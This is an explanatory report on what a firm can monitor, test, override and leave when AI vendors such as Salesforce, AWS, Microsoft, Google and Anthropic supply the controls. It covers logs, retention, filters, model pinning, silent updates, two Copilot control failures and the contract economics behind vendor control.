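# What a firm can monitor, test and override when its AI vendor supplies the controls

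## What does it mean to oversee AI through a vendor's controls?

Most firms that use artificial intelligence get it from another company, either as a feature of business software or by having their own programs send requests to a model that the other company runs. The supplier decides which records the firm can read, which settings it can adjust and how long each version stays available. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its own business and answers for the results. A vendor is any company that supplies the AI to the deployer, whether it develops the model, hosts it in the cloud or makes software with AI built in. A deployer that oversees AI through a vendor's controls relies on governance features, which are the logs, filters, reports, settings and stop functions that vendors build into their products for customers.

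Several vendors often stand between a deployer and the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a network of organisations, in which one company is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work. The researchers extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, so private deals are left out. A bank that buys a finished assistant is near the downstream end of this network, and a decision by any company upstream of it can affect its customers.

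### One customer's question

A hypothetical mid-sized bank uses a customer-service assistant built into one vendor's software. The software calls a second company's model, which runs on a third company's cloud. Products like this are ordinary. Salesforce, which makes customer-service software, sells an AI platform called Agentforce. One option runs on Anthropic's model Claude, hosted on Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running other companies' models. Salesforce (2025) markets this combination to regulated industries, including financial services.

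A customer who cannot upgrade a credit card asks in the bank's chat window whether the new card has a minimum credit score. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a training unit for users of its software, covers almost the same case. The software selects a prompt template, a set of standing instructions with gaps, and fills the gaps with the customer's details and a passage from the bank's help articles. The bank's administrators decide what data the software may use and can write their own templates, though Salesforce supplies many ready-made. The employee at the service desk cannot see the template.

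Salesforce's software can replace names and card numbers with placeholders before it sends text to the model. This masking applies when the software suggests replies to a human employee. Salesforce has turned it off for agents, which answer customers on their own, to improve performance and accuracy, according to its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025). A bank that lets an agent talk to customers directly therefore sends their details to the model unmasked.

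The bank cannot follow a question once the prompt is sent to the model, and it may not know which model answers. Salesforce's *Supported Models* describes Agentforce's default option as a "managed mix of trusted models", which the vendor puts together. In 2025, Salesforce advised customers to ask their account executive which model their own setup was using. If the bank has chosen the Claude option, the prompt goes to AWS, not Anthropic. Model developers cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore does not see the bank's traffic, although it trained the model and decides when to retire it.

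AWS can log every request and response in full, with the exact model version in each entry. But according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log is off by default and goes only to the account that made the call. Salesforce manages the connection to the model, so that account is presumably Salesforce's, in which case the bank can neither turn on the log nor read it.

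Whether AWS itself keeps the text depends on the model. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. For the newer Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because the developer makes such review a condition of access. Salesforce does not list the Fable models, so this does not affect the bank for now. But the rules change quickly. In June 2026, an earlier version of *Data retention* required customers to allow sharing with the developer before using certain models, including Fable 5. AWS now shares no content with developers. InfoQ (2026) reported at the time that security teams had received no advance notice. It also found that one of the two Bedrock interfaces recorded its activity under a separate label, so alarms for ordinary Bedrock activity would miss a change to the retention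 setting.

Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* explains that the software scores the model's answer for toxic language on a scale from 0 to 1, restores any masked names and displays the result. An employee can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion, but an AI agent sends its answer straight to the customer, within rules that the bank set beforehand. Salesforce's audit trail holds the prompt, the unfiltered answer, the toxicity scores and any feedback, all with time stamps. The bank gets these records only if it has turned on data collection.

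### Monitor, test, override, leave

For a firm that relies on a vendor's controls, overseeing AI means being able to monitor the system, test it, override it and leave it. A firm can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a bank with excellent logs can monitor its system but can't leave it if it has no alternative to switch to.

Monitoring means knowing what the system is doing while it works. It requires a record of each question and answer, an indication of which model and instructions produced the answer, and staff with time to read the record. The audit trail gives the bank much of this. Salesforce says the trail also includes the exact data the software added to each prompt, which would let staff trace an answer about credit scores to an outdated help article.

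Testing requires a set of questions with known good answers, a place to run them away from real customers, and a system that stays the same between tests. Salesforce supplies the Agentforce Testing Center for this purpose. The bank can use it for black-box testing, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. It cannot examine how the model reaches an answer, because the developer keeps the training data, architecture and parameters, as Manoles (2026) points out in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*.

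Overriding means blocking or correcting an output, or halting the system, and it requires a point where somebody can still step in. With suggested replies, that point is obvious because nothing goes out until an employee sends it. With an agent, the bank has to write its interventions in advance by choosing which topics the agent may handle, which actions it may take and which conditions send a conversation to a human. These rules limit what the agent does for customers but don't change the model, so a fault in the model will recur in the next conversation the rules don't cover.

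Leaving means being able to move to another model, another vendor or human staff without the service collapsing. It requires an alternative that the bank has already tested, copies of the bank's instructions and records in a form that works elsewhere, and enough notice. Salesforce lets customers connect a model under their own contract with the model's provider, which makes the model fairly easy to replace. Salesforce itself is harder to replace because the customer records, templates and escalation rules are all stored in its software.

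### Three ways of obtaining AI

How much a firm can monitor, test and override depends heavily on how it gets the model. The bank in the example buys AI inside finished software. It could instead write its own assistant and call a hosted model through a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Or, if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), the bank could download them and run the model on its own machines.

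| | Inside purchased software | Through a programming interface | From downloaded weights on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | What the software maker chooses to record | All that the firm sends and receives, but not the workings of the vendor's service | Everything, including the configuration |
| Test | The assistant as a whole, from outside | A named model version, from outside, while the vendor offers it | A fixed file, for as long as the firm keeps it |
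| Override | Answers, through the maker's settings | Answers, through the firm's own code | Answers, and the model itself through further training |
| Leave | Hard, because records and workflows sit in the product | Easier, though each new model needs fresh tests | No vendor can withdraw the file, but the firm must run any replacement too |

The left-hand and middle columns differ more than they may appear to. A bank that calls Claude on Bedrock from its own AWS account can turn the invocation log on or off, writes every instruction that its own program sends and sets its own data retention policy. A bank that connects its own model to Salesforce's software falls between the two columns because it has its own contract with the model provider, but its requests still pass through Salesforce's filters and templates.

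Downloaded weights do not change unless the firm changes them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) leaves such models out of its study of undisclosed changes unless somebody also hosts them, since only a host can alter a model without telling the customer. This benefit goes only to whoever runs the file, so a firm that rents an open model from a host is back in the middle column. For example, OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b. One host, Together AI, discloses the compressed number format in which it serves them, but another, Groq, does not, although such compression can affect the answers. Even a firm that runs the file itself did not train the model, so it has to test for weaknesses like anyone else, and it also needs the hardware and specialists.

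### Where a system can change

A hosted assistant can start to behave differently even if nobody has changed the model. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by layer. At the model layer, a vendor alters the weights, for instance by further training, or compresses them. The system layer is everything around the model that shapes its answers: hidden instructions, safety filters, document retrieval, tool access, the routing of requests between models, and limits on computing effort. The surface is the chat application or programming interface through which people reach the system, and the same model can behave differently in each.

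In the bank's case, Anthropic is responsible for the model layer, and several companies share responsibility for the system layer. Salesforce writes ready-made templates and runs the toxicity filter, AWS runs the hosting service, and the bank supplies its articles and agent instructions. A new and odd answer about credit cards could come from any of them.

The same model gives different results depending on where it runs. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own interface has no such filter. According to Salesforce's *Infrastructure and Sub-processors* (2026), some of its products that use OpenAI temporarily reroute customer data to Azure when the normal connection fails. Unless Salesforce has arranged otherwise, customers of those products could get a different filter during an outage.

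People testing a model can easily overlook whether they are using it through a chat application or a programming interface. Of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that offer both, none discloses which exact model version serves the chat application. A compliance officer at the bank who tries a few questions in Anthropic's consumer app may therefore learn very little about the assistant on the bank's website.

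### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

To rely on a test result, a firm needs to be able to request the same model it tested. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the vendor can point to different snapshots over time. Version pinning means requesting a particular snapshot by its identifier, so that the firm stays on it when the vendor points the alias to a newer one.

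An alias can stay the same while the vendor changes the model behind it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five explain in their product documentation how to pin a snapshot, and only two publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently refers to. Customers also cannot always tell from an identifier whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated identifiers that refer to fixed snapshots.

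The bank chooses from Salesforce's model identifiers, not Anthropic's. Each identifier works like a snapshot until its model retires and like an alias afterwards. Salesforce announces a shutdown date and recommends that customers test the replacement. After that date, it sends requests for the old model to the new one. Its documentation still describes the Claude option in Agentforce as running on Claude Sonnet 4, but a table further down the same page shows that requests for Claude Sonnet 4 now go to Claude Sonnet 4.6. An administrator who read only the top of the page would enter the wrong model in the bank's records.

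Pinning a model version fixes only the model layer, so the vendor can still change filters, hidden instructions and routing. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and no disclosure ties it to a named version and date. Such updates have occurred at more than one layer.

### Who answers for the result

Bank supervisors hold that a bank cannot outsource responsibility, and vendors' terms also place responsibility on their customers. "Customer assumes all responsibility for Agent output," Salesforce told its customers in 2025, and for a related product it specifies that this includes accuracy, safety and compliance with the law. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* assigns responsibility for generated content to AWS's customer, which in this example is Salesforce. AWS may suspend Salesforce's access if Salesforce breaks the rules or does not reply to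 AWS's questions. AWS sends those questions to the email address on Salesforce's account, so the bank would have to hear about the questions or a suspension from Salesforce.

There is a decent case for putting much of this responsibility on the deployer. The bank decided to let an assistant talk to its customers, wrote the help articles and chose the topics, and it knows those customers better than any vendor does. But a regulated user may not know about risks that arise further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for this: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks appear only when several suppliers' components work together in live use. The third problem is the most difficult, because full disclosure by every vendor would not remove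 it. The paper also suggests that those who create or increase a risk should arguably share accountability for it.

Banks already validate, monitor and document the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. Manoles argues that models from outside developers may disrupt validation, monitoring and the ability to challenge a model's assumptions, because the bank can observe the system only from outside and the developer may update it without notice. This is accurate for a bank that buys a finished assistant but too pessimistic for one that runs a fixed model file on its own machines.

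Suppose the assistant gives the customer the wrong minimum credit score. The same afternoon, the bank can correct the help article, tighten the agent's instructions, or send all such questions to staff. If the article was right and the instructions had not changed, the cause lies with Salesforce, AWS or Anthropic, and the bank, which receives the customer's complaint, needs one of them to confirm it.

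## Which controls do AI platforms offer, and which do they keep?

A bank in that position can check the records and settings its platform provides before it asks the vendor anything. These differ between platforms, and between plans from the same vendor. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and customers oversee it through Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. OpenAI and Anthropic sell business plans for ChatGPT and Claude. Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Amazon Bedrock sell access to models to firms that write their own software.

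### Records of use

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot conversations separately from the audit records of their use. According to Microsoft, an audit record lists the user, the time, the application, the files that Copilot opened and their sensitivity labels, and the name and version of the model. It includes only identifiers for the messages. Their text is stored in Exchange mailboxes, partly in hidden folders, and the firm sets separate policies for how long to keep it, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*. An investigator who wants to know what answer an employee received needs both records.

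Anthropic's Enterprise plan has a similar split. Owners can export an audit log of the past 180 days, but it omits chat titles and text. The text is available through a separate data export or the Compliance API, which lets a firm's own monitoring tools fetch events, chats and files. Anthropic keeps the events for six years, according to its *Design your compliance integration*, but starts recording them only when the firm turns on the API. A firm that does so after an incident will therefore find almost no earlier events. Only one person in an Enterprise organisation, the Primary Owner, can turn on the API, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Chats last as long as the firm's retention policy allows, unless the employee deletes them sooner.

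If a bank builds its own assistant on Anthropic's API, the Compliance API supplies administrative events but no prompts or responses, so the bank has to save those itself.

On the two cloud platforms, the customer can collect the full text of requests and answers. AWS writes Bedrock's log to the customer's own storage once the customer has turned it on. CloudWatch, AWS's log service, accepts requests and answers of up to 100 kilobytes, so a firm that sends the log only there needs a second destination for anything longer. On Google's platform, the customer sets up logging for each model. According to Google Cloud's *Log requests and responses*, the customer can also choose what fraction of requests to record, to save on storage. If the bank recorded 10% of requests, about nine in ten customer complaints would concern an exchange it had not recorded.

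| | What the customer can collect | On from the start? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Events, files opened and model version; text separately | Yes with enterprise licences, no with small-business ones | Events 180 days; text by the firm's own policy |
| Claude Enterprise, through the Compliance API | Events, chats and files | No | Events six years; chats by the firm's own policy |
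| Claude through Anthropic's API | Administrative events, no text | No | Six years |
| Amazon Bedrock | Full text of requests and answers | No | In the firm's own storage |
| Google's agent platform | Full text of all requests, or of a sample | No | In the firm's own storage |

OpenAI saves chats on its business plans until the user deletes them. Owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can set a retention period instead, but OpenAI requires at least 90 days.

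Price affects how long a firm can look back. The 180-day limit on Copilot events is short for a bank, since a customer may complain, or a supervisor may ask, well after that. Microsoft's E5 licence extends some other audit records to a year, but *Control 3.1*, part of an online guide to Copilot for financial firms, warns that Copilot records are not included and that the firm has to write a custom policy for them. Even with that policy, the records are lost after 180 days unless the users hold the right licence, according to a related walkthrough, *Control 1.7 — Portal Walkthrough*.

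On its platform, Microsoft charges extra for logs of other companies' AI applications, and the customer has to turn on this logging. Anthropic's cheaper Team plan has no audit logs, Compliance API or custom retention, according to a comparison in codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*.

### Filters and lists of permitted models

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that customers can adjust for four kinds of content: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filter scores each answer for how probable harm is and how severe it would be, and blocks the answer if a score reaches the customer's threshold. Customers can change the threshold without asking Google, and they can also turn the filter off. It is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so a bank that has never opened these settings may have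 no adjustable filter in place. However, sample code on the same page marks medium blocking as the default. Because the page is inconsistent, an administrator would do well to set the threshold explicitly rather than rely on either stated default.

A firm may want to receive the filter's scores without any blocking so that it can apply its own rule. This setting requires Google's permission, and Google restricts it to some customers. If the firm turns the filter off instead, Google returns no scores.

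Google also commits not to update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released. This helps with testing because a firm that pins a model version on Google's platform also keeps the same adjustable filter, which pinning does not usually ensure. The commitment does not cover the filters that customers cannot adjust.

Microsoft's equivalent settings protect the customer's data. Data loss prevention (DLP) policies are rules that stop Copilot from processing files with certain sensitivity labels, or prompts that contain data such as card numbers. By the end of 2025 Microsoft had planned to open the policy on prompts to every licence tier. Microsoft supplies a ready-made version in simulation mode, which reports what the policy would have caught but blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting.

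Firms can also restrict which models their staff use. Anybody with access to Google's platform can use every model in its catalogue until an administrator sets a policy. According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, the administrator must name each model individually, so a rule such as "only Google's models" is impossible. If the policy lists forbidden models, staff can use any model that Google adds later. A bank that has to validate each model before use therefore needs a list of permitted models, which blocks new ones until somebody approves them, and it needs somebody to maintain that list.

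Microsoft previously let administrators allow or bar outside developers such as Anthropic and xAI only for the whole organisation. In *Admins will be able to enable third‑party model providers for specific users* (2026), it announced that from late April they would be able to do so for particular users and groups. A bank could then try Claude in one department first.

### What stays with the vendor

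None of these settings gives a firm access to the vendor's own instructions to the model. Microsoft's description of the Copilot audit record lists fields for plugins, files and model versions, but none for the text that Microsoft adds to a prompt. Anthropic's transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines replace the system prompt (the hidden instructions) with a marker and omit the definitions of the tools Claude could use, so a reviewer can see Claude's actions but not everything that influenced them.

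The transcripts also omit Claude's reasoning. Like many current models, Claude writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but Anthropic removes these "thinking blocks" from what its Compliance API supplies. If Claude gave an employee a wrong figure for a loan, the bank could read the question, the documents retrieved and the answer, but would have to guess which step produced the error.

Vendors also control the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that look for harmful content or misuse. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* states that customers cannot modify or disable Gemini's core protections against severe harms. Customers see the result and a short code for the reason. Some of Google's codes are informative, such as the one for sensitive personal information, but others are just "other" or "unspecified". If a filter blocks a legitimate question about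 a mortgage and returns "other", the bank's staff learn little about why. Microsoft's audit record similarly has a yes-or-no flag for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, but omits the score or rule behind the flag.

Vendors may also read customers' text when they look for misuse, and the contract affects whether a customer can refuse. If Google's classifiers flag something suspicious, Google Cloud may store the prompts for up to 90 days and have employees examine them. Customers on its standard terms can apply for an exemption, which Google has to approve, while customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

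The newest models come with stricter terms. Google stores every prompt and response for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos for up to 30 days, and opting out may not be possible. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must also let Google share this data with Anthropic. AWS shares no such data, so a bank's choice of cloud determines which companies may see its prompts to the same model. Anthropic offers a log of its access to customers' data only on request. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* excludes Enterprise chat, as well as Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

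Copilot's audit record includes the model's name and version, so a firm can find out afterwards which model answered a request. The firm usually has much less control over which model the platform routes the request to.

### When the default decides

ThoughtSpot makes software for analysing business data, and its assistant, Spotter, uses other companies' models to answer questions about that data. In November 2025, ThoughtSpot's *Weekly release notes* (2026) introduced Auto Select, a mode in which ThoughtSpot picks the model using its own benchmarks. Under "Action required", the company told customers to change a setting if they wanted to stay on Azure OpenAI or Google Gemini. Customers who did nothing would get new models as ThoughtSpot adopted them, which was the option it strongly recommended.

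Auto Select was then using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. On 23 February 2026, ThoughtSpot made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running on Google's cloud, the default for generating answers. A customer that had missed the November notice presumably changed both model developer and cloud provider without anyone at the firm deciding to. ThoughtSpot did announce the model and the date, but it installs releases automatically, so the notice helped only customers who read it in time.

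Customers who acted on the notice may have gained less control than they expected, because the new setting selects a provider, not a model version. On 9 November, ThoughtSpot had switched the default model of its Spotter Agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o because response quality had fallen. Two weeks later it switched back. Both models come from OpenAI, so a customer that selected Azure OpenAI could apparently still go through changes like these. For more control, a firm could connect a model under its own contract, an option that ThoughtSpot extended to Claude on Bedrock in February.

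Microsoft made a comparable decision for far more customers when it turned on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers of Copilot and related products from 7 January 2026. Administrators could turn the models off, but Microsoft warned that some features might then disappear. In the European Union, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom, the models stayed off unless an administrator opted in. The models fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment on where it stores and processes European customers' data.

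In the spring, Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Anthropic's models inside its Office applications, starting with Excel and PowerPoint. Changing either this setting or the general one leaves the other as it was. According to Microsoft's notice, copied in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, the models would be available in these applications from 4 May 2026 if the customer made no change. The notice covered European and British customers, including those with the general setting off, subject to capacity. A European bank that found the general setting off in January would therefore have needed to check the new setting by May to know whether its staff could use Claude.

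Vendors sometimes choose the cautious default. Google, for example, keeps web search off for other developers' models in any project that belongs to an organisation, until an administrator allows it. But a vendor can change a default, or add a new setting beside the old one, after a firm has finished its review.

### Controls that cover less than their names suggest

Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data in the cloud, lets administrators list the AI models that their staff may use. In a 2026 note on a software change, Snowflake disclosed that it had fully enforced the list for five AI functions, such as the one that generates text from a prompt, but not for nine other groups of functions, which included translation, transcription, summarising and the removal of personal details. A query that used one of these functions could succeed even if the administrator had restricted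 the model behind it.

According to the note, Snowflake's older summarising function uses Mistral 7B, from the French developer Mistral, and its redaction function uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A firm that had excluded Mistral's models could therefore have been sending documents to one whenever an analyst asked for a summary. The gap affected only customers that had tried to use the control by changing the list from its default value, "All".

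After Snowflake closed the gap, queries that the same firms had run for months could fail with an authorisation error. Snowflake supplied a search that finds which of the functions a firm had used in the previous 90 days. A query can still use a model that is not on the list if the user's role has permission for that model, because Snowflake checks the role's permissions first.

Other platforms have similar limits. Google's model policy covers models in Google's public catalogue but not those a firm has placed in its own registry on the platform. AWS describes Bedrock's log as covering all invocations in an account, but notes that it captures calls through one endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) and not through another, bedrock-mantle. If a developer at the bank switched a program to bedrock-mantle, the log would stay on but would no longer record that program's calls.

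Microsoft's DLP rule for labelled documents applied to files in Microsoft's own cloud storage but not to the same files on a laptop or a network drive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) says the company planned to extend the rule to all locations from mid-April 2026. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) points out that customers did not have to edit their policies. The coverage of a firm's policy therefore changed while its wording stayed the same.

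### Two failures in Microsoft Copilot

A careful administrator can find most of these limits in the documentation. Two faults in Copilot were harder to discover because the controls did not work as Microsoft had designed them to.

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found a gap in Copilot's audit log on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on it. Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log records that Copilot opened it. When Korman asked for the summary without a link to the file, the log did not record the access. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read through documents without the log showing it. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this also happened by accident, so firms with no dishonest employees probably had gaps in their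 logs too.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which told him in early August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of another security company, Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the fault lasted for at least about a year. Microsoft rated it "important" but not "critical", and for that reason did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. The news outlet heise also reported, in *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months*, that Microsoft had told neither the affected customers nor the public. A bank that had used the log in an internal investigation that spring would not have heard from Microsoft that entries might be missing.

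Customers reported the other fault on 21 January 2026. Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although they had set DLP policies to prevent this. Microsoft posted an advisory in its administrators' portal on 3 February, blaming a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix in stages, which it expected to complete by 24 February, so some customers may have had the fault for about a month after the first reports. According to CPO Magazine, emails from before 20 February may have been affected, and it is unclear when the fault began.

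Customers were better informed this time, but the advisory came thirteen days after the first reports. Microsoft's statement, which Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reproduces in full, stressed that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The first point matters because one employee could not use the fault to read another's drafts. The second is hard to accept as it stands, because customers had set the policy to keep labelled text out of Copilot altogether, even when the author of an email was the one asking, and it failed to do so in those two folders.

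An affected administrator could easily miss the fault. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) is by a Microsoft 365 specialist whose own organisation was on the list of those affected, but who learned of the fault from a reader's comment after the fix had arrived. A customer could have tested for the fault by putting a confidential label on an email, sending it, and asking Copilot Chat about its subject. The article reasonably asks why Microsoft had not caught the fault with this simple test.

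Korman found the missing log entries in a similar way. He knew which file he had just asked Copilot to summarise, so he could tell that the log was wrong. Somebody who had only the log would have seen nothing unusual. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. They too knew what to expect, because they had been working with those settings themselves.

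A firm whose only record is the vendor's log therefore cannot use it to check the vendor, because it has nothing to compare the log with. Keeping its own log is the most complete solution, but even a few planted tests help. For example, an administrator can open a known file through Copilot at a known time and then look for the entry. Such tests find only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. This one would have missed the fault Korman found unless the administrator had happened to ask for a summary without a link.

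## Why do vendors limit their customers' control?

Microsoft alone decided whether to tell customers that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. Economists have asked since at least the 1970s why one side of a deal gets to make such decisions, though they usually had older technology in mind, such as printing presses. Their explanations apply even to a well-meaning vendor, which would still keep a good deal of control, partly because control is profitable and partly for reasons its customers might accept.

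### Decisions the contract leaves open

A bank and an AI vendor can agree on price, uptime and data storage in advance, but they cannot list everything that might come up over several years. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes the specific rights that a contract spells out from the residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In its example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

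A bank is in the publisher's position when its vendor announces a retirement date for an old snapshot and the bank needs three more months to test the replacement. If the contract does not mention extensions, the vendor decides whether to grant one, because it controls the model and the service. The two can still reach a deal, and in Grossman and Hart's model they always do, since renegotiation there costs nothing. But because the vendor can refuse, it can charge more than if the bank had secured the extension at the start.

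A contract may also leave out the right to inspect. Grossman and Hart generally assume that a buyer can audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary, but they concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be residual, meaning that it stays with the owner unless the contract grants it to someone else. A bank whose contract does not mention the vendor's hidden instructions can see them only if the vendor agrees.

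Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. The owner of a business can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole business. Similarly, a bank that finds a model's fixed safety filter too strict on questions about debt cannot remove the filter and keep the model. Vendors sometimes exclude customers altogether. Abraham and Bucknall recount that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products.

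Hart and Moore use a yacht to illustrate the effect on investment. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to one wealthy customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the customer's agreement, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, expects half, or 120, and learns it. By the same reasoning, a bank has less to gain from building tests for one particular assistant if a software maker and a model developer can each end the arrangement.

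This theory also supports the vendors. Hart and Moore conclude that control should tend to go to the party whose investment matters most, and Grossman and Hart warn that buying a supplier can weaken its managers' incentives. A developer that spends heavily on training a model has a good claim to decide how to use the weights. Its claim to withhold a bank's own logs is much weaker, because letting the bank read them does little to reduce the return on training. The model's written reasoning is a harder case, since a competitor could train on it.

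Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The model is therefore more useful for working out who can refuse what than for predicting how a large AI company will divide up its rights.

### After the customer has built on the product

A customer's position usually weakens once it has invested in a supplier. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe the same risk for a supplier. A publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $1,500 to run the press and $4,000 for the investment. The next best customer at that site would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can push the rent down almost to that level, so the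 owner risks losing up to $2,000 a day.

Economists call this hold-up, and either side can do it. A newspaper with no other press nearby loses a lot of money if printing stops, so the press owner could demand more than $5,500 and blame breakdowns or maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues note that such behaviour is hard to prove in court.

Most AI customers are in the newspaper's position. Suppose a bank has written its templates and escalation rules in one vendor's software, and a supervisor then asks for records older than the standard log keeps. If the vendor offers longer retention only in a paid tier, it can charge up to roughly what the bank would spend to switch vendors, even if storing the records costs the vendor very little.

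Several suppliers compete for a contract, and afterwards the winner has an advantage over the others because it controls assets specific to the relationship. The economist Oliver Williamson called this shift the "fundamental transformation" (quoted in Farrell and Klemperer, 2006, *Coordination and Lock-In*).

Reputation restrains vendors to some extent. Klein and colleagues consider the threat of lost future business a major reason why firms can rely on contracts at all. But customers can punish a vendor only for what they know about. They notice a price rise because they pay it, but few ever learn of a gap in a log, so the vendor may lose no business over it.

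The danger also depends on how quickly the customer needs the service. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, because a book can wait and be printed elsewhere. A bank's overnight AI summaries of old documents are like books, but its live customer-service assistant is more like a newspaper, so gaps in the assistant's contract matter more.

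Farrell and Klemperer study competition when customers find it costly to switch. Sellers often offer a bargain to win a customer and charge more later. Similarly, when shops advertise only some of their prices, the advertised ones tend to be bargains and the others poor value. The notice period before a vendor retires a model is like an unadvertised price. A buyer will probably compare models on price and quality first, so a generous notice period wins a vendor few customers, even though the period matters a great deal once the buyer has built on the model.

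Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition before the sale usually protects customers less well than the simplest models of switching costs suggest. In those models it is enough, because vendors pass their expected later profits on to new customers as discounts. A vendor that publishes one retirement policy for everybody also risks losing new customers if it treats existing ones badly. But a threat to leave is less credible in a market with few vendors, and a discount is poor compensation for a missing control, since a bank that saved money in the first year still cannot reconstruct a conversation that nobody recorded.

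### Effort the customer cannot see

Even a contract that covers every eventuality is of limited use if the customer cannot tell whether the vendor has kept to it. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses deals in which one party's effort affects the result but the other party sees only the result. In its numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The owner cannot simply pay for effort, because a breakdown may come from poor work or bad luck. Under the best available contract, the repairman makes half the effort that the owner would require if it were visible, and the machine runs for half as long on average.

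An AI vendor's computing effort is similarly hard to see. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a supplier that chooses, out of the customer's sight, which model to run and how many tokens to use for reasoning. Tokens are the short pieces of text that vendors count to measure and bill use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could bill for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but run the 70-billion version, or a heavily compressed copy, to save on hardware. A single wrong answer would be little evidence of a substitution, since the large model also makes mistakes.

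Billing by the token creates the opposite temptation, to inflate usage. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, which the vendor could report as four and charge twice as much. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a method in which a model works through a question several times and the answers are compared. A vendor could run more attempts than necessary and reorder them so that each one seems to have been needed, and even the most powerful audit could not reliably detect this. These papers show what a vendor could gain, but they are not evidence that any particular vendor cheats.

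Holmstrom proves that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. By that logic, even a partial record of the model version and computing used for each request has value. Benchmarking would supply such information, but six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict it explicitly or have terms on competing products that may discourage it.

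Part of the explanation is that Holmstrom's result assumes a contract that ties payment to the new information. Most AI customers pay for use, whatever the quality of the answers. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay for performance instead. The customer first makes a cheap, rough check of an answer, such as its length, and pays for a closer evaluation only when the first result warrants it.

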